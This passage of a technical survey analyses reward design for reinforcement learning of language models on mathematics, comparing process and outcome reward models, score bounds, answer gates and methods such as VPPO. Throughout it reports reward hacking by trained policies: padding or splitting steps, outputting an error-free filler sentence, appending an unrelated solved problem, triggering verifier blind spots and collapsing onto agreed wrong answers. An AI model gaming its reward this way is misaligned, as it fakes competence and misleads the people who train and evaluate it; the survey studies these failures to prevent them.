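| Clip, threshold 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Delta | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Clip and the minimum don't reward splitting correct steps, but both reward merging steps when this hides an error. Delta gives a one-step solution no step reward because it drops the last step's score. A policy could avoid this by merging all its work into one step and putting the answer in another. The total would then be 1 again, and the text containing the error would have a return of 1 instead of 0.

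Counting tokens instead of steps would not solve the problem, because the policy also controls how much it writes. If a solution has four steps of 40 tokens each and three are correct, 75% of the tokens are in correct steps. Tripling the length of the correct steps raises this to 90%. Dividing solutions into fixed-length pieces, as Li and colleagues do, prevents the policy from creating more steps with extra line breaks, but longer solutions can still have more pieces. Judging only the whole solution avoids the count altogether, but the policy can still learn to produce text that the PRM misjudges.

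### What a PRM mistakes for reasoning

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied that problem by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only process reward model (PRM) scores as the reward. They used two different PRMs and gave each solution a single score between 0 and 1, so extra steps did not add reward.

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its score for the last step served as the reward. During training, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems never exceeded 3–4%. Read as probabilities, the later scores implied that most solutions would succeed, when nearly all were wrong.

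Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again to find out what the PRM was rewarding. If the higher scores reflected better reasoning, rewording should have made little difference.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

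Training raised the reward by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain, the part that depended on wording alone. The other 57% survived rewording, but it does not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy stayed close to zero. Tiwari and colleagues describe the result as elaborate but flawed reasoning, and some of the flawed content evidently scores well however it is worded.

The 43% figure would be too high if rewording lowered the scores of solutions in general. This is unlikely, because rewording ordinary solutions in a separate test changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by an average of only −0.02. But the comparison does not include reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would have been a more direct check.

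Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained to locate the first error in a solution, so Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so it scores well, much like the empty replies PURE's policy wrote when trained without known answers.

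This PRM's score seems to depend little on whether a solution addresses the question. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question, the score fell by just 0.07 on average. When they instead changed the numbers in the question so that they no longer matched the solution, the score fell by 0.85. The PRM therefore detected contradictions well, but a sentence without any mathematics contains nothing that could contradict the question.

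The experiment shows that a policy can find these weaknesses through ordinary training, but it is a poor guide to how often they would matter in practice. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and they are very hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Even a perfect PRM might not have raised accuracy much, because the policy wrote so few right solutions to reinforce. The experiment also lacked a success reward, such as the 5 that Gao and colleagues give for a right answer. With that reward, the opening sentence would have scored far below any solution with a right answer, although a policy that almost never answers correctly would seldom receive it.

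Rahman and colleagues also trained without known answers, and their policy improved by more than 11 points with the final verdict alone. They used a larger model, first trained it on 113,000 worked solutions, and gave no reward for replies in the wrong format, such as those without an answer. Their PRM's written assessments also seem to have mattered. The policy reached only 34.0% when trained with a version of the PRM that accepted or rejected steps without explaining why, compared with 41.13% when the PRM gave explanations. Yet the version without explanations scored slightly higher on ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can locate the first error, at 67.5 against 65.7. A PRM's ability to find errors in existing solutions therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work as a training reward.

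## Outcome reward models: their exploits and the bounds put on them

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one score, so the number of steps never enters the reward as a count. With the weights that Gao and colleagues used, and without the KL penalty, a solution that the ORM scores at $r$ has a return of

$$r + 5\,\text{Correct}(q, s)$$

An extra step raises this return only if the ORM scores the longer solution higher, and all the extra steps together can add at most 1. But a policy can still exploit an ORM by finding text that the ORM scores highly even though the answer is wrong.

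### An estimate of something already known

In Gao and colleagues' test, adding an ORM to the success reward left greedy accuracy on MATH almost unchanged (30.57%, compared with 30.58%). They suggest that an ORM only estimates what the success reward already records exactly.

The formula supports this explanation. A perfect ORM would score every right solution 1 and every wrong one 0, so the return would be 6 or 0 instead of 5 or 0. Any other effect of an ORM comes from scores that differ from these. Some of those differences could be useful, such as scoring a lucky guess below a sound derivation. But they can't exceed 1, compared with a reward of 5 for a right answer, and they had no measurable effect in this run.

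An ORM matters more when the training problems have no known answers, or have answers that a program can't easily compare. Its mistakes also matter more on these problems, because there is no success reward to correct them. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that PPO with a reward model alone worsened a language model's performance.

### Which mistakes a policy can exploit

A verifier, meaning any program or model that judges answers, can accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong solutions it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right solutions it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. If the errors are random, a right solution earns more than a wrong one by an average of

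$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Training can work even when $J$ is small. In one experiment from the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which corresponds to $J = 0.2$. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Other models tolerated much less, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

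Errors that depend on the text are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to write whatever triggers them. In a controlled test on arithmetic problems, researchers gave a checker a flaw that made it accept wrong solutions containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. With a flaw triggered by the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy already wrote the trigger and how much advantage the trigger gave it.

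Learned verifiers have unintended triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the language model judge tended to accept. In another experiment, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

The problem remains even when the verifier is shown the known answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested rule-based checkers, which compare a solution's answer with the known one. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but they rejected an average of 14% of right answers, often because of an unusual format. When a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked the rejected solutions during training, the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

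They next trained a verifier of the same size for this task. In a test on existing solutions, it recovered 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, compared with 49% for the untrained verifier, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6%. The verifier's rewards rose above those that GPT-4o gave the same solutions, a sign of reward hacking.

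In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text easily fooled verifiers that write out their reasoning, while those that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a verifier that explained its judgments gave the better training reward. Explanations may help a verifier judge ordinary solutions without making it harder to fool with strange ones.

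### Solving a different problem

*ScalePRM*, which reports the same experiments as Rahman and colleagues' *SPARK*, describes an exploit that uses ordinary text. The reward was a learned verifier's yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, made without known answers to compare against. One verifier was an ORM that gave only this verdict, and two others judged each step before giving it. The policy learned to attempt the given problem, write an answer, and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifier judged the whole text and approved it.

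In the published example, Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. The problem gives her total time at two speeds, $s$ and $s + 2$ kilometres per hour, and asks how many minutes the outing takes at $s + \tfrac{1}{2}$. The policy correctly finds $s = 2.5$, but gives 2.5 as its final answer instead of 204 minutes. It then multiplies the matrix $(-1 \;\; 10)$ by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, gets the right result, and repeats the exercise. The verifier gives this solution a reward of 1.0.

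With the two verifiers that judged steps, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With the ORM, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed, so a shorter run would have made the ORM look safe. In all three cases, accuracy on the 500-problem MATH subset and on two AIME competitions fell to nearly zero.

The researchers stopped this exploit with format rules that a program can check. A solution earns a reward only if it has exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and no text after the answer. With these rules, the ORM's verdict raised average accuracy from 29.67% to 33.53%, compared with 38% for the success reward. The rules work because this exploit needs a second answer, but they don't stop the verifier from accepting a wrong solution in the correct format.

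### Rewarding agreement

*ScalePRM* also tested a reward that replaces the known answer with the policy's most common answer among 16 solutions. At first, accuracy kept pace with that of a policy trained on the success reward, but it collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer in every solution.

If nine of the 16 solutions give the same wrong answer and seven give the right one, the wrong solutions receive a reward of 1 and the right ones 0. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of +0.88 and −1.13, so training increases the wrong answer's majority.

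*Co-RL* (2026) analyses this process for a problem with one right answer and one competing wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance that a solution gives the right answer, $K$ is the number of solutions (taken to be odd, to avoid ties) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p = \eta\, p(1 - p)\, G_K(p)$$

where $G_K(p)$ is positive if $p$ is above one half and negative if it is below. With three solutions, for example, it equals $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$. A policy that starts at 55% therefore moves towards always being right, and one that starts at 45% towards always being wrong. Hard problems are the most likely to fall on the wrong side. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

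The collapse can go further, with the model giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with this reward. It answered 0 to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, although its reasoning had already reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$. All its solutions agreed, so each earned a reward of 1.0. When every solution in a group has the same reward, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and the reward no longer changes the policy.

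Agreement can still be a good training signal for a while. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured how majority-vote rewards changed five models. The errors on different questions were as unrelated as those from random rewards, so they largely cancelled within a batch, and the updates pointed in nearly the same direction as updates based on known answers. Training on known answers still gave better results eventually. The analysis also fits the collapse, because a model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every question, and those errors do not cancel.

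### Bounds on a single score

An ORM for mathematics usually outputs a probability, so its score can't exceed 1. Scores from reward models for general conversation often have no upper limit. These models are trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, and only the difference between the two scores matters in training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to bound such scores, but none of its experiments involved mathematics.

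A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained with PPO on about 33,000 conversation examples, with the reward given once, at the end of each response. Capping the reward at 5, using $\min(r, 5)$, reduced reward hacking. The cap lowered the reward model's scores but raised the win rate, which is how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

A separate comparison covered rewards that depend on other scores. The table gives win rates after one epoch, adjusted for response length. A rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model.

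| Reward | Formula | Win rate | Length compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | $r$ | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Running standardisation | $(r - \mu)/s$ | 0.0% | 3.5 times |
| Running clip | $r$, limited to $\mu - s$ to $\mu + s$ | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Min-max scaling | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log \sigma(r - r_{85})$ | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
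| Centred sigmoid | $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Here $\mu$, $s$, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the running mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the scores during training. The score of the starting model's response to the same prompt is $r_{\text{ref}}$, and about 85% of that model's responses score below $r_{85}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

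Fu and colleagues do not explain why the running clip failed. One possible reason, given its formula, is that the ceiling rises with the scores it should limit. Suppose the scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the ceiling at 2. If the policy learns an exploit that raises the mean to 6 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the ceiling rises to 7, and a response that scores 6 now earns 6 instead of 2. Running standardisation has a similar weakness, since it always rewards a response for beating the recent average. With a fixed ceiling, a policy whose responses already reach the ceiling gains nothing from a higher score.

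Min-max scaling also uses running values, but each extra point adds less reward as the range of scores grows. If scores have ranged from −5 to 5, one more point adds 0.1. If an exploit raises the maximum to 15, one more point adds 0.05. The incentive weakens but never disappears, which may be why the win rate under min-max scaling fell in a second epoch. The win rate stayed high under the centred sigmoid, where moving from the reference score to 2 points above it adds 0.38, while moving from 4 points above to 6 adds only 0.016.

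Fu and colleagues argue more generally that very large rewards make PPO's value model harder to train. They prove that when the reward at each token is less than 1 in absolute value, the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is a million, so it guarantees little. Without the KL penalty, a tighter limit of 0.25 holds, because the sigmoid reward arrives only once and lies between 0 and 1.

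Their measurements give a more practical reason to limit high scores. The reward model estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another by taking the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. This estimate followed the measured win rate up to about 0.8 and was unreliable above that. An estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, and raising the score further can increase the sigmoid by at most 0.2.

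The log-sigmoid reward closely resembles the Clip remedy for step scores. When $x$ is far from zero, $\log \sigma(x)$ is close to $\min(x, 0)$, so the reward has an upper bound of zero and no lower bound. It prevented the collapse seen with unchanged scores, but the model ended slightly worse than it began. This result doesn't directly test Clip, which Gao and colleagues combined with a success reward.

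*ODIN* (2024) tested clipping each score to a fixed range, from $-c$ to $c$, also on conversation tasks. A suitable $c$ improved the results, but a very tight limit such as $c = 1$ could stop the policy from learning from better responses. Like Clip's threshold, $c$ needed careful tuning. *ODIN*'s own method, a reward model that separates length from quality, performed best in its own experiments but had a win rate of 0.0% in those of Fu and colleagues, so results of this kind may not carry over between set-ups.

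A bound also largely preserves the order of the responses, and GRPO's normalisation can enlarge the small differences between their rewards. If four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above their reference, the sigmoid rewards are 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. GRPO would turn these into advantages of −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less under GRPO, but they attribute this to GRPO having no value model to stabilise. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate under GRPO fell as the reward rose, and ended near 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without it.

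Limits on a score help when exploits score higher than honest responses. They would not have stopped the policy in *ScalePRM* from appending solved problems, because those solutions earned 1.0, the same score as a correct answer.

### Right answers by wrong methods

Comparing the final answer with a known one avoids most of these exploits, but it rewards a right answer however the policy found it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how often language models reach right answers by guessing or searching when a problem calls for a derivation. One model, asked to find a formula for a sequence, worked out the first terms (1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9), guessed a formula based on the golden ratio, and checked that it fitted.

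A panel of language models checked solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for such shortcuts. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. On the harder problems, the panel flagged 44.1% of GPT-4.1's right answers, the highest share of any model, and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, the lowest.

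These figures are rough. On 300 expert-labelled solutions, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but if those error rates applied everywhere, the panel would undercount shortcuts only where they make up more than about 30% of solutions. Their definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In one of their examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and the model finds them by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the matching product proves that the answer is right.

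Ren and colleagues found further evidence that shortcuts inflate scores when they told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems. Under the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

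Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers encourages this behaviour, but they did not test this. Such training can favour guessing over giving up. If a right answer earns a reward of 5, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5, while giving up earns nothing. The paper's comparison of model versions does not settle the question, because the trends differ and developers change much more than the reward between versions. Shortcuts became less common in successive GPT and Gemini models, but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

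A verifier that checks the reasoning could withhold the reward for a lucky guess. This may partly explain why, in *ScalePRM*, the verdict of the verifier that explained each step led to an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the success reward. But looking for wrong steps is a poor way to find shortcuts, because a guess followed by a correct check may contain no wrong step. When Ren and colleagues tried a checker of this kind on solutions with right answers, it passed 14.7% of those with shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of the sound ones for minor errors.

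## Letting the final answer decide when step scores count

Checking only the final answer rewards lucky guesses, and a learned score for the reasoning can reward padding. Most of the training schemes described so far add the two signals, so a high reasoning score can partly offset a wrong answer. Some designs instead use the final answer to decide whether the reasoning score counts, or which part of a solution it applies to.

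### Scoring the reasoning only when the answer is right

A hard gate gives a wrong solution no reward, however well its steps score. With Gao and colleagues' weights and a plain sum of scores from a process reward model (PRM), the return becomes

$$R = \text{Correct}(q, s)\left(5 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\right)$$

The gate cuts the return of the padded wrong solution in the earlier example from 7.88 to 0. But the same padding raises the correct solution's return from 7.3 to 12.88, so a gate also needs a limit on the total reward for reasoning.

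Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, combine a hard gate with such a limit. They trained on 105 exam problems, each with three linked parts, the last of which usually asks for a proof. A language model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the policy's proof with a human one, decides whether it is correct, and scores its reasoning from 1 to 5. If $p$ is the reasoning score, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, p/4) & \text{if the solution is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

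A correct solution therefore earns 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for a reasoning score of 1, 2 or 3, and 1.0 for a score of 4 or 5. The table compares this rule with two looser ones on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong solutions scoring at least 3 for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft (wrong solutions can earn some reward) | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None (the two scores are added) | 39.13% | 34.2% |

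Softening the gate lowered the score by 4.35 points, and removing it lowered the score by 6.52. The test set has only 46 problems, so these drops equal two and three problems. Three training runs with the hard gate also differed from one another by up to two problems.

The last column shows the risk more clearly. Because the problem states the claim to prove, a policy can copy the conclusion and write plausible but invalid steps leading to it. The 0.0% is probably due to the rule that wrong solutions earn nothing, since the judge's instructions still allow a wrong solution to score 3.

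Removing the gate can do harm even if the weights stay the same and every right solution still outscores every wrong one (at least 0.7 against at most 0.4). Tu and colleagues trained with GRPO on groups of only two solutions. If both are wrong but one scores higher for reasoning, normalisation gives that one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, the same advantages a right and a wrong solution would get.

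The hard gate prevents this, but the policy learns nothing from the good steps in failed attempts. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, both solutions in a group of two fail 64% of the time, and those groups provide no learning signal.

Tu and colleagues reduce this drawback by giving the policy solutions to the first two parts of each problem as hints during training. These hints seem to account for most of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 19.57% without hints and 34.78% with hints written by o3-mini. It reached only 21.74% with the same gate and reward but hints taken from unrelated problems.

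The gate also depends on the judge's verdict, because a program can't check these proofs. When two of the researchers graded 20 randomly chosen solutions, they agreed with the judge on 19.

### Padding inside correct solutions

Extra steps can't accumulate reward in *H2R*, because the judge scores each solution once and reasoning scores above 4 add nothing. Padding can still raise the reward if the judge scores longer explanations higher, but by at most 0.3. In a group of two correct solutions, normalisation would enlarge even a gain of 0.1 in the same way.

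Solutions did become longer. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 1,089 tokens after this training, compared with 598 after ordinary GRPO without hints. The number of intermediate conclusions rose from 2.8 to 5.7. Accuracy also rose, from 15.0% to 22.0% on AIME 2024 and from 10.7% to 15.3% on AIME 2025, so at least some of the added text was probably useful. Tu and colleagues did not train a model with hints and no reasoning score, so their results don't show whether the score itself favours length.

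They also cite the rise in the average reasoning score as evidence against reward hacking. This evidence is weak because the policy was trained to raise that score, and exploiting the judge's errors would raise it too.

### Rewarding the sound start of a failed solution

Liu and colleagues make the opposite choice in Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), the method whose policy learned to split its steps. They use the PRM only when the final answer is wrong, and then give the solution one fixed reward for the correct part before its first error.

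Failed solutions often contain useful steps. Of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88% had at least one sound step, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first error. Liu and colleagues also had a policy continue from the sound beginnings of failed attempts on AIME 2025. For eight of the 30 problems, at least one continuation succeeded although all 32 original attempts had failed. However, the continuations had more chances to succeed, because the policy made 32 of them from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per problem.

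The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and } t \text{ is the last token} \\ \lambda & \text{if the answer is wrong and } t \text{ ends the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the main experiments. The rewarded prefix is the sound part without the short stretch just before the error, which Liu and colleagues leave out to discourage step splitting.

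Extra steps add no reward because $\lambda$ appears only once. Thirty sound steps that each score 0.9 would add 27 to a raw sum, but here they add 0.5, the same as three steps. However, training still reinforces more text when the prefix is longer, and the policy exploited this by splitting its steps.

A step counts as wrong if the PRM scores it below 0.8. On 1,700 wrong solutions with labelled errors, this rule found the exact step in 63.2% of cases and stopped before the error in 25.0%. It found no error in 4.5%, and those solutions receive no reward. The rule would reward a mistake only in the remaining 7.3%, where it stopped after the error. A threshold of 0.9 would reduce that share to 4.5% but find the exact step less often.

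To turn these rewards into advantages, Liu and colleagues subtract the group's average credit per token and do not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the result for a group of eight solutions, assuming the rewarded prefix makes up a third of each wrong solution.

| Right solutions in the group | Tokens in a right solution | Rewarded prefix of a wrong one | Rest of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
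| 0 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 6 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

VPPO reinforces sound opening steps even when every solution fails and the success reward provides no training signal. But when most solutions succeed, the average reward rises above 0.5, and even sound opening steps get a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues set these negative advantages to zero for their strongest starting model.

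They also prove that this signal can greatly reduce the number of samples needed in a simplified problem, where each of $H$ steps has two options and only one path leads to the answer. That number grows at least as fast as $2^H/H$ with the success reward, but only slightly faster than $H$ with VPPO. The proof assumes the PRM never misjudges a step.

### How much VPPO helped

VPPO did better than the averaged step scores described earlier, which did worse than the success reward alone on all three models. Liu and colleagues also compared VPPO with a method from a 2025 paper on "spectral policy optimization". That method gives a wrong solution a higher reward when a larger share of its steps come before the first error. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

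| Model | Success reward alone | Share of sound steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The comparison with the share of sound steps may not test that idea fairly. In that comparison, a wrong solution earns a reward of $1/(1 + e^{\beta x + \gamma})$, where $x$ is the share of sound steps. With the constants that Liu and colleagues report, $\beta = -10$ and $\gamma = 20$, even a wrong solution with sound steps almost to the end would earn less than 0.0001. The step judgments could then matter only in groups where every solution failed and normalisation enlarged the tiny differences.

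VPPO's advantage over the success reward is 1.4 to 1.9 points, but part of it comes from dropping the standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues also dropped it from ordinary GRPO, GRPO's averages rose to 34.0%, 37.0% and 43.3%, leaving VPPO ahead by 1.0 to 1.5 points. With the standard deviation restored, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% or less under VPPO, worse than under the success reward alone. That model's gain without the standard deviation also depends heavily on one competition, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

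VPPO may help policies solve problems they otherwise could not, which Clip and Delta did not seem to do. The share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 points higher on the three models with VPPO than with the success reward alone. With 16 attempts, the differences were +3.6, +2.2 and −0.8 points.

Rewarding a failed solution for a sound start helps, and the size of that reward matters little unless it is too large. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged between 35.3% and 35.4% with $\lambda$ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.9, where such a solution receives nearly as much reward as a successful one, accuracy fell to 33.0%, lower than with the success reward alone.

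All three models belong to the Qwen3 family, and Liu and colleagues call for tests on other families. They also say step splitting needs to be better explained and needs a more principled remedy than leaving out a stretch of text whose length they chose by experiment.

### Milestones, loop penalties and answer overrides

A third design gives partial credit for progress but lets certain final answers override it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tested this on one AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The correct answer is 117, and a common wrong answer is 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice.

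After each solution, a 32-billion-parameter language model checks for five milestones, such as factorising the equation. They are worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, rising in value so that the policy has less reason to stop after the easy ones. The full reward is

$$R = \max\left(0,\; b - 0.3\,L - 0.5\,F\right)$$

where $b$ is 1 for an answer of 117, 0.6 for 118, and otherwise the sum of the milestones reached. $L$ is 1 if the solution goes round in circles without reaching 117, and $F$ is 1 if it does not end with an answer in the required format.

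The loop penalty is meant to stop the policy from repeating early steps for credit, though repetition would not increase the reward even without the penalty, because each milestone counts only once. The penalty does give the policy a reason to avoid loops in wrong solutions, since a wrong solution that reaches the first three milestones earns 0.20 without a loop and 0 with one. A correct solution earns 1 whether or not it loops, so padding it does not change the reward.

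Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the success reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with the milestones raised it to 92.2%. Accurate partial credit can therefore lead a policy to an answer it rarely finds by itself. But the researchers wrote the milestones by hand for this one problem, and they did not test the loop penalty separately.

The policy can also settle on a near miss if it earns credit. The researchers trained another copy of the model to avoid the right answer before reinforcement learning began. With milestone rewards, its average reward rose to about 0.6, while its accuracy stayed at 0%. An answer of 118 earns exactly 0.6, but so does a solution that reaches all five milestones and gives another wrong answer.

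### The case against step rewards

DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that introduced GRPO, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1. The report gives three reasons. General reasoning has no clearly defined steps. Neither models nor people can label steps both accurately and at scale. A learned reward model is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it complicates training and uses more computing power. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions, but trained R1's reasoning with rule-based rewards.

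VPPO addresses some of DeepSeek's objections. The first error in a solution is easier to define than a correct score for every step, and running the PRM added little to the training time. But VPPO still relies on step labels that the policy writes, and the policy exploited them. Its gains of one or two points also come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's objections were about much larger-scale training.

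Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a stronger negative result in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle, one based on linear equations and one on logical inference. Half of the puzzles had no valid solution, and the models had to recognise this.

They divided solutions into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They tried rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately, and combining the two rewards with weights. The step rewards came from a language model judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, or from measures of the policy's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful learning signal on any model or puzzle type. They report no accuracy figures for these attempts, so it is unclear whether the step rewards did harm or made no difference.

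Errors by a learned judge cannot be the whole explanation, because matching intermediate values does not require a learned judge. The puzzles may have been unusually difficult for step rewards. On the equation puzzles, all three models trained with GRPO learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct for half of them. Step rewards would have had to move the policy away from this easy source of reward.

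Adding a known correct solution to every group ensured that the policy always had a success to learn from. On the equation puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 50.0% to 99.3%, but Qwen3-0.6B reached only 60.6%. The method needs a full worked solution to each training problem, while the success reward needs only an answer.

The disagreement is partly about which problems the policy is training on. If it already solves a fair share of them, the success reward provides a signal without much computation, and the step rewards tested so far have added little. Step rewards can help more when nearly every attempt fails, as the AIME problem shows, but the puzzles show that they do not always help in such cases.

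### A learned verifier for whole proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer that a program could check, so rule-based rewards like those used for R1 do not apply. DeepSeek did use a learned reward for these problems. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a verifier that scores a whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

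The verifier learned from proofs that experts had scored. At first, it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the verifier's criticisms were real. They multiplied the meta-verifier's score by the reward for accurate scoring, so a convincing critique earns no reward if the verifier's score is completely wrong. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier.

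The policy also has to assess its own proof. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the policy's own score and $m$ the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment, a correctly formatted response earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1 - |s' - s|\right) m$$

The table gives the highest reward available in five cases.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
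| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Unlike a hard gate, this rule can give a failed proof some reward, but only if the policy reports the failure. A proof that the verifier scores 1 always receives at least 0.76, so a failed proof can never receive more than a successful one.

The verifier scores the proof as a whole, so extra steps do not each add reward. But the scoring rules penalise missing details and not unnecessary ones, so a policy that has not learned how much detail the verifier requires may score higher by explaining too much. Shao and colleagues report no test for padding.

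As the policy improved, they retrained the verifier on new proofs that were harder to judge, accepting the burden warned of in the R1 report. To label a proof, they ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

Mathematicians graded the final proofs, which makes it unlikely that the policy had merely learned to fool its verifier. The policy solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results depended on extensive search, with 64 initial proofs for each problem, 64 checks of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable policy without the verifier, so the results do not separate the effect of the learned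 reward from that of the search.
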